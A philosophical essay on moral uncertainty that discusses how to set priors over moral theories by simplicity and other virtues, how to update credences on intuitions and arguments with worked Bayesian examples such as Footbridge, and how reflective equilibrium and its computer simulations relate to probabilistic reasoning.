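To estimate a rate of moral error from the historical record, a historian must first decide what to count. Suppose she studies 20 past societies, each confident of 50 moral views, and judges that five of each society's views were gravely wrong. The error rate is 100% if she counts societies with at least one such error and 10% if she counts views. Based on this record, she could reasonably be almost certain that her own society is wrong about something and still be 90% confident of a typical view. The rate per view would also change if she split one broad view about women into separate views about voting, property and education. Neither rate measures how often moral *theories* are false.

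The record still counts against extreme credences. A person who is 99% sure of utilitarianism would need a reason to think her certainty is more reliable than that of the many people who have been equally sure of their own moral views, and Huemer's account of progress doesn't provide one for any particular theory. The record also supports a larger catch-all for unformulated theories. If someone with 30% in each of the three families and 10% in the catch-all doubles the catch-all to 20%, each family falls to about 26.7% and the odds between them stay the same. But the record doesn't favour 20% over 15% or 30%.

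## Setting starting credences by simplicity and other virtues

Many philosophers would set starting credences by the merits of the theories, giving more credence to one that is simple, for example, or that explains a lot. These merits are usually called theoretical virtues. The record of past moral error does little to settle how someone should divide her credence between the theories she knows, and if she gives each theory an equal share, the result depends on how finely she has divided the list.

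The prior for a moral theory is the credence it would deserve if we set aside the moral judgments we are about to use as evidence. A doctor can easily tell her prior from her evidence because she has the prior before the test result comes back. But someone who first hears of utilitarianism at eighteen already thinks it wrong to push people off bridges, so her prior is not a credence she once held.

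If the woman in the two-theory example finds her reaction to Footbridge twice as probable on deontology as on the rival theory, she should move from even odds to 2:1 in favor of deontology. If she had already started at 2:1 because pushing the man seemed wrong, the same update would take her to 4:1, and she would have counted one reaction twice. When she sets her prior, she needs to set aside only the judgments she will later update on. Her confidence that everyone's well-being matters can help set the prior, as long as it didn't come from the cases she plans to consider later.

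### Truth and usefulness

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a theory can be simpler by positing fewer entities, containing fewer adjustable parameters, making fewer extraneous assumptions or giving a more unified explanation. In ethics, philosophers mostly measure simplicity by the number of factors a theory treats as basic, and utilitarianism has only one. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science quoted in Belot's *Sober as a Judge*, finds it obvious that simple theories may be beautiful and easy to remember, but he finds it hard to explain why a theory's simplicity should be evidence about what the world is like.

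Unity is easier to connect with truth. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) imagines that a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment. A power cut explains this better than a burnt-out bulb and a separate crash, because two separate faults would rarely coincide. But if the owner comes home after six months to find both off, separate faults are the better explanation, since power cuts are short and either device could have failed at any time. The power cut is the simpler hypothesis in both cases, but it is more probable only when it makes the evidence less of a coincidence. Similarly, a single moral principle behind many verdicts deserves extra credence only if it makes those verdicts less of a coincidence.

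Explanatory power also bears on whether a theory is true, but it mostly belongs in the likelihood ratio. If a theory explains someone's verdicts well, those verdicts are more probable on that theory, so she will credit it when she updates on them. Raising the theory's prior for the same reason would repeat the mistake of counting Footbridge twice.

Determinate guidance, a definite answer in every case, is mainly a practical virtue in a theory. The true theory may leave some choices open, however inconvenient that is. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that will in fact do the most good. When she has to choose, she follows the rule of doing whatever she can foresee will do the most good. She finds this rule a good guide even though she thinks it is false as an account of rightness, so a rule can be very useful to someone who gives it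 no credence.

A theory's fit with other knowledge bears directly on its truth. Suppose a theory entails that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they could have chosen otherwise. Someone with credence 0.4 that people can ever choose otherwise can't give the theory a credence above 0.4, however plausible she finds its verdicts.

Weighing the virtues against each other is hard. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, complains that philosophers have no agreed rules for deciding which theory fits best overall. He also points out that they rarely survey a debate and conclude that an opponent's theory has the better balance of virtues.

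### Why a simpler theory might be more probable

Sepielli observes that philosophers tolerate complexity in a moral theory but, other things equal, tend to give more credence to a simpler one. They find a theory with one fundamental factor more plausible than a theory with two, a point on which he refers to Shelly Kagan, author of *The Limits of Morality* (1989). Sepielli thinks that if philosophers are right to favor simpler theories in this way, and if well-being is at least one of the things that matter, utilitarianism becomes more probable, though far from certain.

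The rules of probability don't justify this habit. Two factors require two claims, which are less likely to be true together than either is alone, but the utilitarian also makes two claims. She holds that well-being matters and that nothing else does. The pluralist, who believes in several basic factors, accepts the first claim and denies the second. It follows that "well-being matters" is at least as probable as utilitarianism, but not that utilitarianism is more probable than pluralism.

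One of the better arguments Huemer examines starts from the fact that there is a limit to how simple a theory can be but no limit to how complicated. If complexity comes in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probabilities of all the levels have to add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Level n might have a probability of 1/2ⁿ, for example. If the levels count basic duties, one duty then has a probability of 1/2 and six duties have 1/64, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of one duty over six.

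This argument shows only that the probabilities must eventually fall as the number of duties grows. They could first rise to a peak at, say, seven duties. Huemer admits this but thinks such a peak would look arbitrary.

Another argument for giving simple theories more credence is that there are fewer of them, so each gets a larger share. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible basic duties. There are then 10 theories with one duty and 120 with three. If morality is equally likely to have one basic duty or three, each one-duty theory is on average 12 times as probable as each three-duty theory. This favours a one-duty theory such as utilitarianism over a particular list of duties, but not over pluralism in general, because one duty and three duties are still equally likely overall. The same reasoning can also favour a complex theory, since only one theory includes all ten duties,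 unless one also counts the different weights they could have.

A third argument is that scientists prefer simpler theories and have discovered a great deal, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. Huemer replies that philosophy, including ethics, has no comparable record of agreement or successful prediction.

Huemer tests these arguments on two debates outside ethics, about whether the mind is physical and whether properties such as redness exist in their own right. He concludes that none of the arguments supports the simpler view in either debate. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Sober reached a similarly negative conclusion in 2015. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and denies that a simpler theory is in general more probable, other things equal.

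The case for simplicity may be stronger in ethics than in the debates Huemer chose. He thinks the argument from levels works for an astronomer who explains an odd orbit by positing one new planet, because she could also have posited two, or 83. He thinks it fails for the mind because "physical" and "not physical" don't belong to an endless series of options. Basic duties are more like planets, since one can always add another.

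W. D. Ross thought that morality may simply contain several basic duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed duties to keep promises, make amends, return favours, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people, and he didn't claim that the list was complete. He held that a theory's fit with the facts matters more than its simplicity. In one of his cases, someone can produce 1,000 units of good for a person by keeping a promise to him, or 1,001 units for somebody else by breaking it. Ross denied that it was obvious she should break the promise.

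The promise is evidence against utilitarianism, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio, and a defender of simplicity could accept it and still give utilitarianism the higher prior. Ross could answer that a prior that peaks at seven duties isn't arbitrary, because seven is roughly how many we find when we reflect on what people owe each other. But then he would be setting the prior with the same judgments he wants to use as evidence. His stronger point is that nobody has shown why morality should have one basic duty instead of seven.

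### Fitting a curve to moral verdicts

Huemer's preferred argument for simplicity is that a simpler theory can fit fewer possible results, so it gains more support when it does fit. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is likely to be simple. Suppose a scientist has measured two quantities, x and y, three times. She could fit the points with a straight line, y = A + Bx, which has two numbers to adjust, or with a parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx², which has three. Some parabola will pass as close as she likes to any three points, but a line will do so only if they happen to lie in a row. If they do, the line gains more support, because it could easily have failed to fit. Similarly, suppose one theory allows two equally likely results and another allows four. The first gives each of its results a probability of 1/2 and the second gives each 1/4, so a result that both allow doubles the odds in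 favour of the first.

Real measurements also contain random errors, or noise. A curve with enough adjustable parts will bend to fit the noise, which is called overfitting, and will then predict badly, because the next measurements will have different errors. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argue that this gives scientists a way to choose between lines and parabolas on the strength of the data. They rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately each kind of curve will predict. Akaike's score for a model is

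2k − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of adjustable parts, L is the probability of the data when those parts are set to fit best, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better, so an extra part is worth having only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1.

Moral theories have adjustable parts too. Ross gave no general formula for weighing his duties against each other, and a pluralist who is free to choose the weights can match a great many verdicts. Powers gives an example of an addition that fits the verdicts too well. Kant's principle that one must never treat humanity merely as a means makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant defended the superiority of husbands over wives, as most people around him did. A clause about the superiority of husbands would make the principle match that verdict. It would also make the principle approve of other inequalities, such as lower pay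 for women. (Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.)

Powers suspects that philosophers still overfit their theories to particular cases. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases, and each new case can tempt a philosopher to add a clause to a theory. Scientists can guard against overfitting by setting some data aside and testing the finished model on them, but Powers doubts that ethics has enough good data for this. Ethics also has no equivalent of looking out of the window to check a weather forecast. Powers therefore uses simplicity only to break ties and recommends caution about strange cases, such as one in which both a trolley and a tractor are heading for five people.

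### Noise and bias

Overfitting is a problem only if some errors in moral judgment are noise, meaning that they vary at random. A scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased rather than noisy. A moral judgment is noisy if the same person, asked again about the same case, might give a different answer for no relevant reason.

Weinberg uses two imaginary devices for telling acids from bases to show why the difference matters. The first is right only 51% of the time, but its errors are random and independent, so with enough readings of the same sample the majority is almost certain to be right. The second is right 95% of the time but always repeats its first answer for a given sample. Suppose the second device tests 15 samples, and there is one theory for every possible pattern of acids and bases, all equally probable beforehand. The theory that matches all 15 readings then has a probability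 of only 46%, the same as for Williams's 15 confident claims. The theories that disagree with one or two readings together have about 50%. So even a theory that fits very reliable data perfectly may be more likely false than true.

McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually a systematic bias, which a preference for simple theories doesn't correct. Kant's view of marriage supports this, because it was a settled prejudice and asking him again would have produced the same answer. The simpler principle happened to be better in his case, but a prejudiced principle can just as easily be the simpler one. The rule that wives must obey their husbands, for example, is simpler than most accounts of marriage.

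If McIntyre is right, the curve-fitting argument gives only a weak reason to favour simple moral theories. It could still apply to verdicts on cases that people find close or confusing, where their answers are most likely to vary.

### Eighty verdicts against ninety-five

An invented example shows how much a preference for simplicity can matter. A woman has reached verdicts on 100 cases. A simple theory with one basic duty matches 80 of them, and a pluralist theory with six matches 95. If a theory is true, her verdicts that conflict with it are mistakes, so she sets her error rate at 20% on the simple theory and 5% on the pluralist one. She starts with odds of 32 to 1 against the pluralist theory, following the formula that halves the probability for each extra duty.

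If the verdicts are independent, the probability of her matches and misses is 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰ on the simple theory and 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵ on the pluralist one. These numbers are tiny, so it is easier to compare their logarithms:

simple theory: 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2 ≈ −50.0

pluralist theory: 95 ln 0.95 + 5 ln 0.05 ≈ −19.9

The gap is about 30.2, so the likelihood ratio is e^30.2, or roughly 13 trillion to 1 in favour of the pluralist theory. The starting odds of 32 to 1 hardly matter. The result doesn't depend much on the error rates either. If she used 20% for both theories, the ratio would be 4¹⁵, or about a billion to 1.

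But her verdicts may not be independent. The 20 that the simple theory misses might all involve using someone as a means, and a single bias could explain all of them. Suppose her 100 verdicts carry only as much information as 10 independent ones. The gap shrinks to a tenth, about 3.02, and the likelihood ratio to e^3.02, or about 20 to 1. Her starting odds now outweigh the evidence, so she favours the simple theory by about 1.6 to 1, a credence of 0.61. The two would balance at between 11 and 12 independent verdicts.

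Akaike's score leads to the same choices if the pluralist's five extra duties count as five adjustable parts. These add a penalty of 10 points. His better fit improves his score by about 60 points if all 100 verdicts are independent, but by only about 6 if they carry only as much information as 10 independent ones.

The calculation also assumes that the pluralist fixed the weights of his duties before seeing the verdicts. If he chose them afterwards, some of his 95 matches came from fitting the weights to those verdicts, and odds of 32 : 1 may be too small a penalty.

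### Simple in which words?

The 32 : 1 ratio came from counting duties, and that count depends on how a theory is worded. Similarly, a falling stone covers about 4.9t² metres in t seconds, and the same law gives a parabola when distance is plotted against t but a straight line when it is plotted against t².

Rewording a moral theory can change its number of basic duties in the same way. Suppose the simple theory's one duty is to maximise well-being, which its author takes to consist of pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement, health and freedom. In a vocabulary without the word "well-being", the theory has six basic duties, one to promote each good. The pluralist could say that all six of his duties are ways of respecting people's claims, and so reduce his theory to the single duty to respect claims. These rewordings leave both theories' verdicts unchanged, but the starting odds are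 now 32 : 1 in favour of the pluralist theory.

One might reply that some words pick out real categories and others merely group things together. Physicists can often defend their choice of variables by citing what they know about the rest of nature. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that there is no universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts of this kind. In ethics, the relevant background fact might be that well-being is a single basic thing and a claim is not, but utilitarians and pluralists disagree about whether that is true.

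The woman can at least check whether the vocabulary changes her answer. If her 100 verdicts are independent, she favours the pluralist theory in either vocabulary. If they carry only as much information as 10 independent verdicts, she favours the simple theory by 1.6 to 1 in the first vocabulary and the pluralist theory by more than 600 to 1 in the second.

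## Updating on intuitions and arguments

A prior leaves out the moral judgments that a person plans to use as evidence, so she has to bring them in next. Most moral philosophers do this without probabilities. They adjust their judgments and principles to each other until the two agree. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun 2024) traces this method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end state reflective equilibrium.

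### Adjusting judgments and principles

The method of reflective equilibrium starts with what Rawls called considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, someone makes such a judgment when she is well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. She then looks for principles that fit her judgments, explain them and give answers in new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, continuing until nothing needs changing.

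Suppose the woman in the two-theory example judges that the driver in Foot's case may steer towards the one person, but the bystander may not push the man off the bridge. The principle "always save the most lives" fits the first judgment but conflicts with the second. She could give up her judgment about the push, but she is surer of it than of the principle, so she adds a ban on using people as means. Then she imagines slipping on a staircase and grabbing a stranger's arm to break her fall. This uses the stranger too, but it seems fine, so she narrows the ban to cases of serious harm. Her principles now agree with all three judgments.

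If she stops there, she has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which the principles match her initial judgments, apart from small corrections. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, favoured wide reflective equilibrium. To reach it, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and her other beliefs, such as those about psychology and personal identity. She might end up rejecting most of her initial judgments, as people do when Marx or Nietzsche converts them. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle, and in practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

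Beliefs about facts can also upset an equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report an example from Manuel Cordes about the British rule against trying someone twice for the same crime. Once DNA tests could produce strong new evidence years after a trial, the rule conflicted with people's moral convictions about particular cases, and Britain relaxed it.

A wide equilibrium can look better supported than it is. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts this as a principle of justice. She then claims further support for it from two theories: that people should be badly off only through their own free choices, and that nobody makes free choices. If her only reason for denying free choice is her original conviction, the two theories give the principle no further support. Daniels therefore required the background theories to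 support a principle at least partly independently of the judgments it already fits. Someone who sets a prior by her reaction to Footbridge and then updates on the same reaction similarly counts that reaction twice.

### Coherence among bad judgments

Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the complaint in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgment is that people have a duty to kill at random. He could be calm, well informed, disinterested and confident, and find principles that fit this judgment, but reaching equilibrium would hardly justify his view.

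One reply is that someone who endorses random killing would have to confront every argument against it, and few people could do that and keep the view. This is a good reply to critics of narrow equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a killer who finds all the arguments unconvincing. Carl Knight compares him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches absurd results, for which nobody blames the procedure. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the creationist has to deal with fossils that don't depend on his opinions, while the killer's data are his own judgments.

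Philosophers could also exclude unreasonable judgments at the start. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly refuse to do this, because they would need to know which judgments are unreasonable before considering the relevant theories. T. M. Scanlon gives a more modest answer, denying that following the method conscientiously guarantees justified conclusions. He says that if two people reach different equilibria, each should look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. This seems right, but Scanlon thereby concedes Kelly and McGrath's main point, because something other than coherence must make that decision better.

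Beisbart and Brun propose separating the method from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Catherine Elgin, who also defends the method, holds that people's initial judgments have some credibility of their own, and that coherence can add to it. If the killer's judgment had no credibility to begin with, that would explain why his equilibrium is worthless. Elgin's view doesn't specify how much credibility a judgment has, but Bayes's theorem gives a way to work it out.

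### Footbridge with numbers

For a Bayesian, the evidence is that the push seems wrong to the woman, and she has to estimate how probable this would be on each theory. Suppose she thinks it has a probability of 0.9 on deontology (D). On utilitarianism (U) she puts it at 0.6, which is still quite high, because utilitarians can explain the reaction as a useful habit. People who recoil from shoving others to their deaths do less harm over a lifetime than people who stop to calculate, so a utilitarian would want parents to instil the habit even if it misfires on an imaginary bridge. (These figures are invented, like the 0.5 she started with.)

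The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her even odds become

1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or 60 : 40 in favour of D.

The footbridge case has changed her credences by only ten percentage points, which is less than many people would expect given how obviously wrong the push seems. The strength of that feeling matters only if a strong feeling is much more probable on D than on U. A strong feeling would also make sense on U, because a useful habit would work better if it came with one.

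If the push had seemed fine to her, she would have learned more. The probability of that reaction is 0.1 given D and 0.4 given U, so her credence in D would have fallen to 0.2. Before imagining the case, she should have put the probability of recoiling at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Her average credence in D afterwards would then be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before. If her figures had implied a different average, she would have been planning to move towards one theory whatever she felt.

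General principles can seem true just as verdicts on cases can, and these intuitions count as evidence in the same way. She may also find it intuitive that a stranger's well-being matters as much as anyone else's. If her having this intuition has a probability of 0.9 on U and 0.6 on D, and is independent of her reaction to the push, she returns to 50 : 50. Someone who considers only reactions to cases will miss much of the evidence for utilitarianism.

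Hesitant judgments can also count as evidence. Joseph Raz objected to Rawls that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it at the start, since other judgments will probably outweigh it later if it deserves to be rejected. Knight gives the example of someone on the far right who is faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If he kept only his confident judgments, he would discard the ones most likely to improve his view. A Bayesian can give each faint judgment a likelihood ratio close to 1, such as 1.1, and seven independent ones would nearly double the odds of the theory they favour.

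### Ten intuitions or one

Suppose the woman thinks of nine more cases in which utilitarianism requires using someone as a means, and each seems as wrong to her as Footbridge. If the ten reactions are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7

This would give her a credence in D of 57.7/58.7, or about 98%, even though each of the ten reactions justifies only a small shift on its own.

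The multiplication is valid only if, once we assume that one of the theories is true, knowing some of her reactions doesn't help to predict the rest. The general rule for two pieces of evidence is

P(E₁ and E₂ | T) = P(E₁ | T) × P(E₂ | E₁ and T)

Now suppose that all ten reactions come from one source, such as an aversion to laying hands on people. Once she has recoiled from the push, anyone could predict the other nine on either theory. If each has a probability of 0.99 on D and 0.98 on U, given the ones before it, the combined ratio is

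1.5 × (0.99/0.98)⁹ ≈ 1.64

and her credence in D is about 62%. The nine extra cases have added only two percentage points to the 60% she had after Footbridge.

Her own ten cases probably fall somewhere in between, and comparing them can help her judge how independent they are. Pushing a man off a bridge, off a railway platform and out of a lifeboat are almost the same case. A surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others doesn't shove anyone, so an aversion to shoving wouldn't predict her reaction. That reaction might still come from a wider aversion to killing, which wouldn't affect her response to a case about breaking a promise. Her upbringing could still have shaped her reactions to all of these cases. If her ten cases provide as much evidence as four independent ones, the ratio is about 5 and her credence in D is about 84%.

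She should also consider how she found the cases. Philosophers who dislike utilitarianism have spent decades inventing cases that make it look wrong. If she picked the ten worst for it out of a hundred, she would need to ask how likely a hundred cases were to include ten like these. That might be quite likely whichever of the two theories is true.

### Where the 0.9 and 0.6 come from

A utilitarian might object that the woman assumed what she is trying to find out when she chose her figures. He could say that her upbringing fully explains the recoil, so its probability is 0.9 on both theories and she has learned nothing from it. A deontologist could update just as correctly from probabilities of 0.95 on D and 0.1 on the other theory, and conclude that she should be about 90% sure of D.

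It helps to break the numbers down. Suppose there is a probability *t* that her reaction to this case depends on whether pushing is in fact wrong. If it does, she recoils on D and doesn't on U. Otherwise she recoils with probability *h*, whichever theory is true, because of her upbringing and similar influences. Then

P(recoil | D) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*h*

P(recoil | U) = (1 − *t*)*h*

Her 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to *t* = 0.3 and *h* = 6/7, or about 0.86. If she kept *h* fixed and lowered *t* to 0.05, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06 and her credence in D about 51%. If she raised *t* to 0.6, the ratio would be 2.75 and her credence about 73%.

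The figures contain a substantial assumption about how far she can trust her reaction, not about which theory is true. Someone could set *t* at 0.3 without having any view about utilitarianism. The reasoning becomes circular if she sets *t* high because she thinks pushing is obviously wrong, or low because a utilitarian would call the reaction a mistake. Daniels's requirement of independent support applies here too.

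Evidence about *t* that doesn't depend on a moral theory is hard to find. A mathematician can trust her hunches about unproved theorems if most of her earlier hunches were correct, but nobody can check moral reactions against a list of answers. Psychologists can show that some reactions change with the wording of a case or have a suspicious origin, which is a reason to lower *t*. A reaction that passes all such tests could still be mistaken. The woman would do better to use a range for *t* than to defend 0.3. If *t* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, a single reaction leaves her credence in D between 51% and 73%.

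### How an argument can change a credence

Arguments raise a different problem, because a philosopher can change people's minds without telling them any new facts about the world. If the doctrine of double effect is false, intended harm loses its special status. Sepielli thinks this makes it more probable, though not certain, that one ought to push the man in Footbridge.

For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in the doctrine and thinks that pushing is wrong if the doctrine is true. If it is false, she thinks there is still a 0.4 probability that pushing is wrong for another reason. For simplicity, she assumes that one ought to push if pushing isn't wrong. Her credence that one ought to push is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a philosopher convinces her that the doctrine is false, this credence rises only to 0.6, because refuting one reason against pushing doesn't weaken the others.

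Philosophers seldom refute a doctrine completely. One well-known challenge to double effect comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined that the side track loops back towards the five. The trolley would still kill them if the body of the one person on the loop didn't stop it. Many people think turning the trolley is still permissible, although saving the five now depends on hitting him. Suppose it seems permissible to our reader too, and that this reaction has a probability of 0.2 if double effect is true and 0.6 if it is false. Her odds on the doctrine go from 3 : 7 to 1 : 7, so her credence in it falls to 0.125. If the loop bears on Footbridge only through the doctrine, her credence that one ought to push becomes 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525.

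In this case, the argument did give her new evidence, namely her reaction to a case she hadn't considered. She also learned from it that the doctrine and the case conflict, which she might not have noticed even if she had known both. A perfect reasoner would already have noticed, but real people often need someone to point out such conflicts.

Other arguments supply nothing but the connection. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, give a short one:

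1. Sacrificing the one person is wrong in at least some trolley cases.
2. No trolley case lets anyone save both the one and the group.
3. So people aren't always required to save as many lives as they can.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in the first premise of a valid argument and 0.95 in the second. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so she should have a credence of at least 0.75 in the conclusion. If her credence in the conclusion had been 0.5, she has learned from the argument that her credences were incoherent.

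She could restore coherence either by raising her credence in the conclusion to 0.75 or by keeping it at 0.5 and lowering her credence in premise 1 to 0.55. The rules of probability permit either, and a utilitarian would choose the second. To decide, she has to ask whether she is surer of her judgment about the case or of the principle it contradicts, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium would.

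### Simulated equilibria

Beisbart and colleagues turned this back-and-forth into a computer model. It represents a topic as a fixed set of sentences, some of which imply others. A simulated person accepts some of these sentences, which are her commitments, and has a theory consisting of one or more principles from the same set. Her overall score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

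Account measures how closely a theory's implications match a person's commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when she gives up commitments she started with, but not when she adds new ones. She chooses the theory that scores best on these three measures together given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, the process always ends.

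The main test used seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4, so 1 and 2 act as rival principles. In one run, the simulated person started with 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. She dropped 2 and adopted 1 as her only principle, since it fits her other three commitments.

Another run started with sentences 3 to 7. The two principles fit equally well, so the program broke the tie at random. It chose a theory made up of 2 and 3, which led the simulated person to reject 4. Sentence 3 then proved not worth keeping as a separate principle, and she gave it up as a commitment too. If the tie had gone the other way, she would have ended with sentence 1 and rejected 6. This illustrates, on a small scale, an old objection to reflective equilibrium, that a person could start from the same judgments and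 end with either of two rival theories.

Beisbart and colleagues then ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they varied the starting commitments at random. The process ended in a state with the highest possible score in 95% of runs, and 75% of those (about 71% of all runs) reached what they call a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In the second, they kept the four sets of starting commitments from their worked examples and varied the weights. This time 88% of runs ended with the highest possible score, and 65% of those (about 57% of all runs) reached a full equilibrium. These results show that the procedure is consistent and usually improves a person's views by its own standard. The simulations included no list of true sentences to check those views against, so the results can't answer Kelly and McGrath's objection.

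Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test the worry that people with different starting points will never agree. In his large simulation study, as summarised by Brun and colleagues, a single simulated person often, but not always, reached the same equilibrium however ties were broken. Two simulated people with different starting commitments rarely reached the same equilibrium, but their views ended up closer and less often incompatible than they had been at the start. Far fewer positions could survive as equilibria than could serve as starting points, so the method can't justify every position. Freivogel concludes that several views may be equally justified.

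Other simulations allowed people to influence one another. In a model by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter, simulated people learned a rule from labelled examples and could see how others had classified the same examples. Groups with more communication were more likely to settle on the same rule. However, people who agree because they followed each other's examples provide less evidence than people who agree independently, just as ten intuitions from one source provide less evidence than ten from separate sources. Richard Lohse simulated citizens who hold different moral doctrines and can consider only a few theories at a time. They were more likely to agree on a conception of justice when more of the doctrines implied it, as Rawls had suspected.

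Folke Tersman argues that if equally competent people reject a judgment, one shouldn't treat it as a considered judgment. People would then start the process with less disagreement. But he admits that with fewer judgments to fit, each person is more likely to find several theories that fit equally well.

All these results depend on how the programmer sets up the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared four versions of it over a wide range of settings. Each version's behaviour depended so much on details such as the number of sentences and the weights that the paper drew no general conclusion about which performed best.

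### Combining the two methods

In the model, a high weight on systematicity works much like a Bayesian prior that favours simple theories, and account plays roughly the role of the likelihoods. The two methods differ more in how they treat a judgment that someone has rejected. If the woman decides that she was wrong about the push and accepts utilitarianism, her principles and judgments will fit perfectly, and only the faithfulness score, with a weight of 0.1, will reflect her earlier contrary reaction. If she uses Bayes's theorem, the factor of 1.5 in favour of D stays in her odds even if other evidence later outweighs it.

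Reflective equilibrium also produces a theory to accept rather than a credence. The share of simulation runs that end in utilitarianism can't serve as a credence in it, because that share depends on which starting points the programmer sampled and how the simulation broke ties, and neither affects how likely utilitarianism is to be true.

Finnur Dellsén has proposed a definition that combines the methods. As Brun and colleagues explain it, a person is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the rules of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that her credences support best. With 60% credence in D and 40% in U, the woman would accept D and its verdicts but keep her 40% credence in U for decisions where much is at stake according to U. Dellsén gives no procedure for reaching reflective equilibrium from incoherent credences.

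Peter Singer has called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because its defenders can include any rival method as another background theory. They could certainly include Bayes's theorem this way. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but says that the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments needs no support from the rest, or that another class doesn't count. A Bayesian can accept this restriction too, provided she gives general principles and verdicts on cases the same chance to affect her credences.

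She will still need something like reflective equilibrium to find theories worth assigning credences to. When she thought about grabbing a stranger's arm on the staircase, she replaced her ban on using people with a narrower ban on using them in ways that seriously harm them. She could not have derived the narrower ban from Bayes's theorem, although she can use the theorem to compare the two bans once she has thought of both. Before counting her judgment about the staircase as evidence, she should divide D's credence between the two versions. If she gave all of it to the narrower ban because it fits that judgment, and then updated on the judgment, she would be counting it twice.

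## When a firm verdict conflicts with a theory

After updating on Footbridge, the woman in the two-theory example gives deontology 60% and utilitarianism 40%. She considers no other theories, so she should be 60% sure that pushing the man is wrong. Yet many people who imagine the case would say they are almost certain it is wrong.

Utilitarianism (U) entails that pushing is permissible. "U is true" and "pushing is wrong" therefore can't both be true, and a person's credences in them can't add up to more than 1:

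P(pushing is wrong) ≤ 1 − P(U)

Someone who is 95% sure that pushing is wrong can give U at most 5%, and someone who gives U 40% can be at most 60% sure that pushing is wrong. The same limit applies to every verdict that U entails, so nobody can coherently be more confident in U than in its least plausible verdict.

People easily break this rule because they form the two attitudes on different occasions. A student hears about Footbridge in a seminar and is 95% sure that nobody may push the man. A month later she reads Bentham, admires his arguments and assigns U a credence of 40%. Some professional philosophers may do the same, since more of them leaned towards consequentialism than towards pushing in a 2020 survey. However, a consequentialist can coherently refuse to push if her version of the theory gives enough weight to rights.

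The student's credences add up to 135%. She could lower her credence in U to 5%, lower her credence in the verdict to 60%, or lower both, for example to 20% for U and 80% for the verdict. The rules of probability allow all of these and don't favour any of them.

To justify 95%, starting from even odds, the woman in the two-theory example would need a likelihood ratio of 19:1. If she kept her earlier estimate of how often her upbringing alone would make her recoil, then to reach that ratio she would have to think it about 94% likely, instead of 30%, that her reaction depended on whether pushing was wrong.

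### Trusting the verdict

G. E. Moore thought that a firm everyday belief could defeat a philosophical argument. Bertrand Russell had argued that Moore couldn't know for certain that he was looking at a pencil. Moore found four assumptions in the argument and replied that he was more certain about the pencil than about any one of them, "let alone all four". McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, sets out the general form of this reply. Applied to Footbridge, it goes:

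1. If utilitarianism is true, pushing the man isn't wrong.
2. Pushing the man is wrong.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

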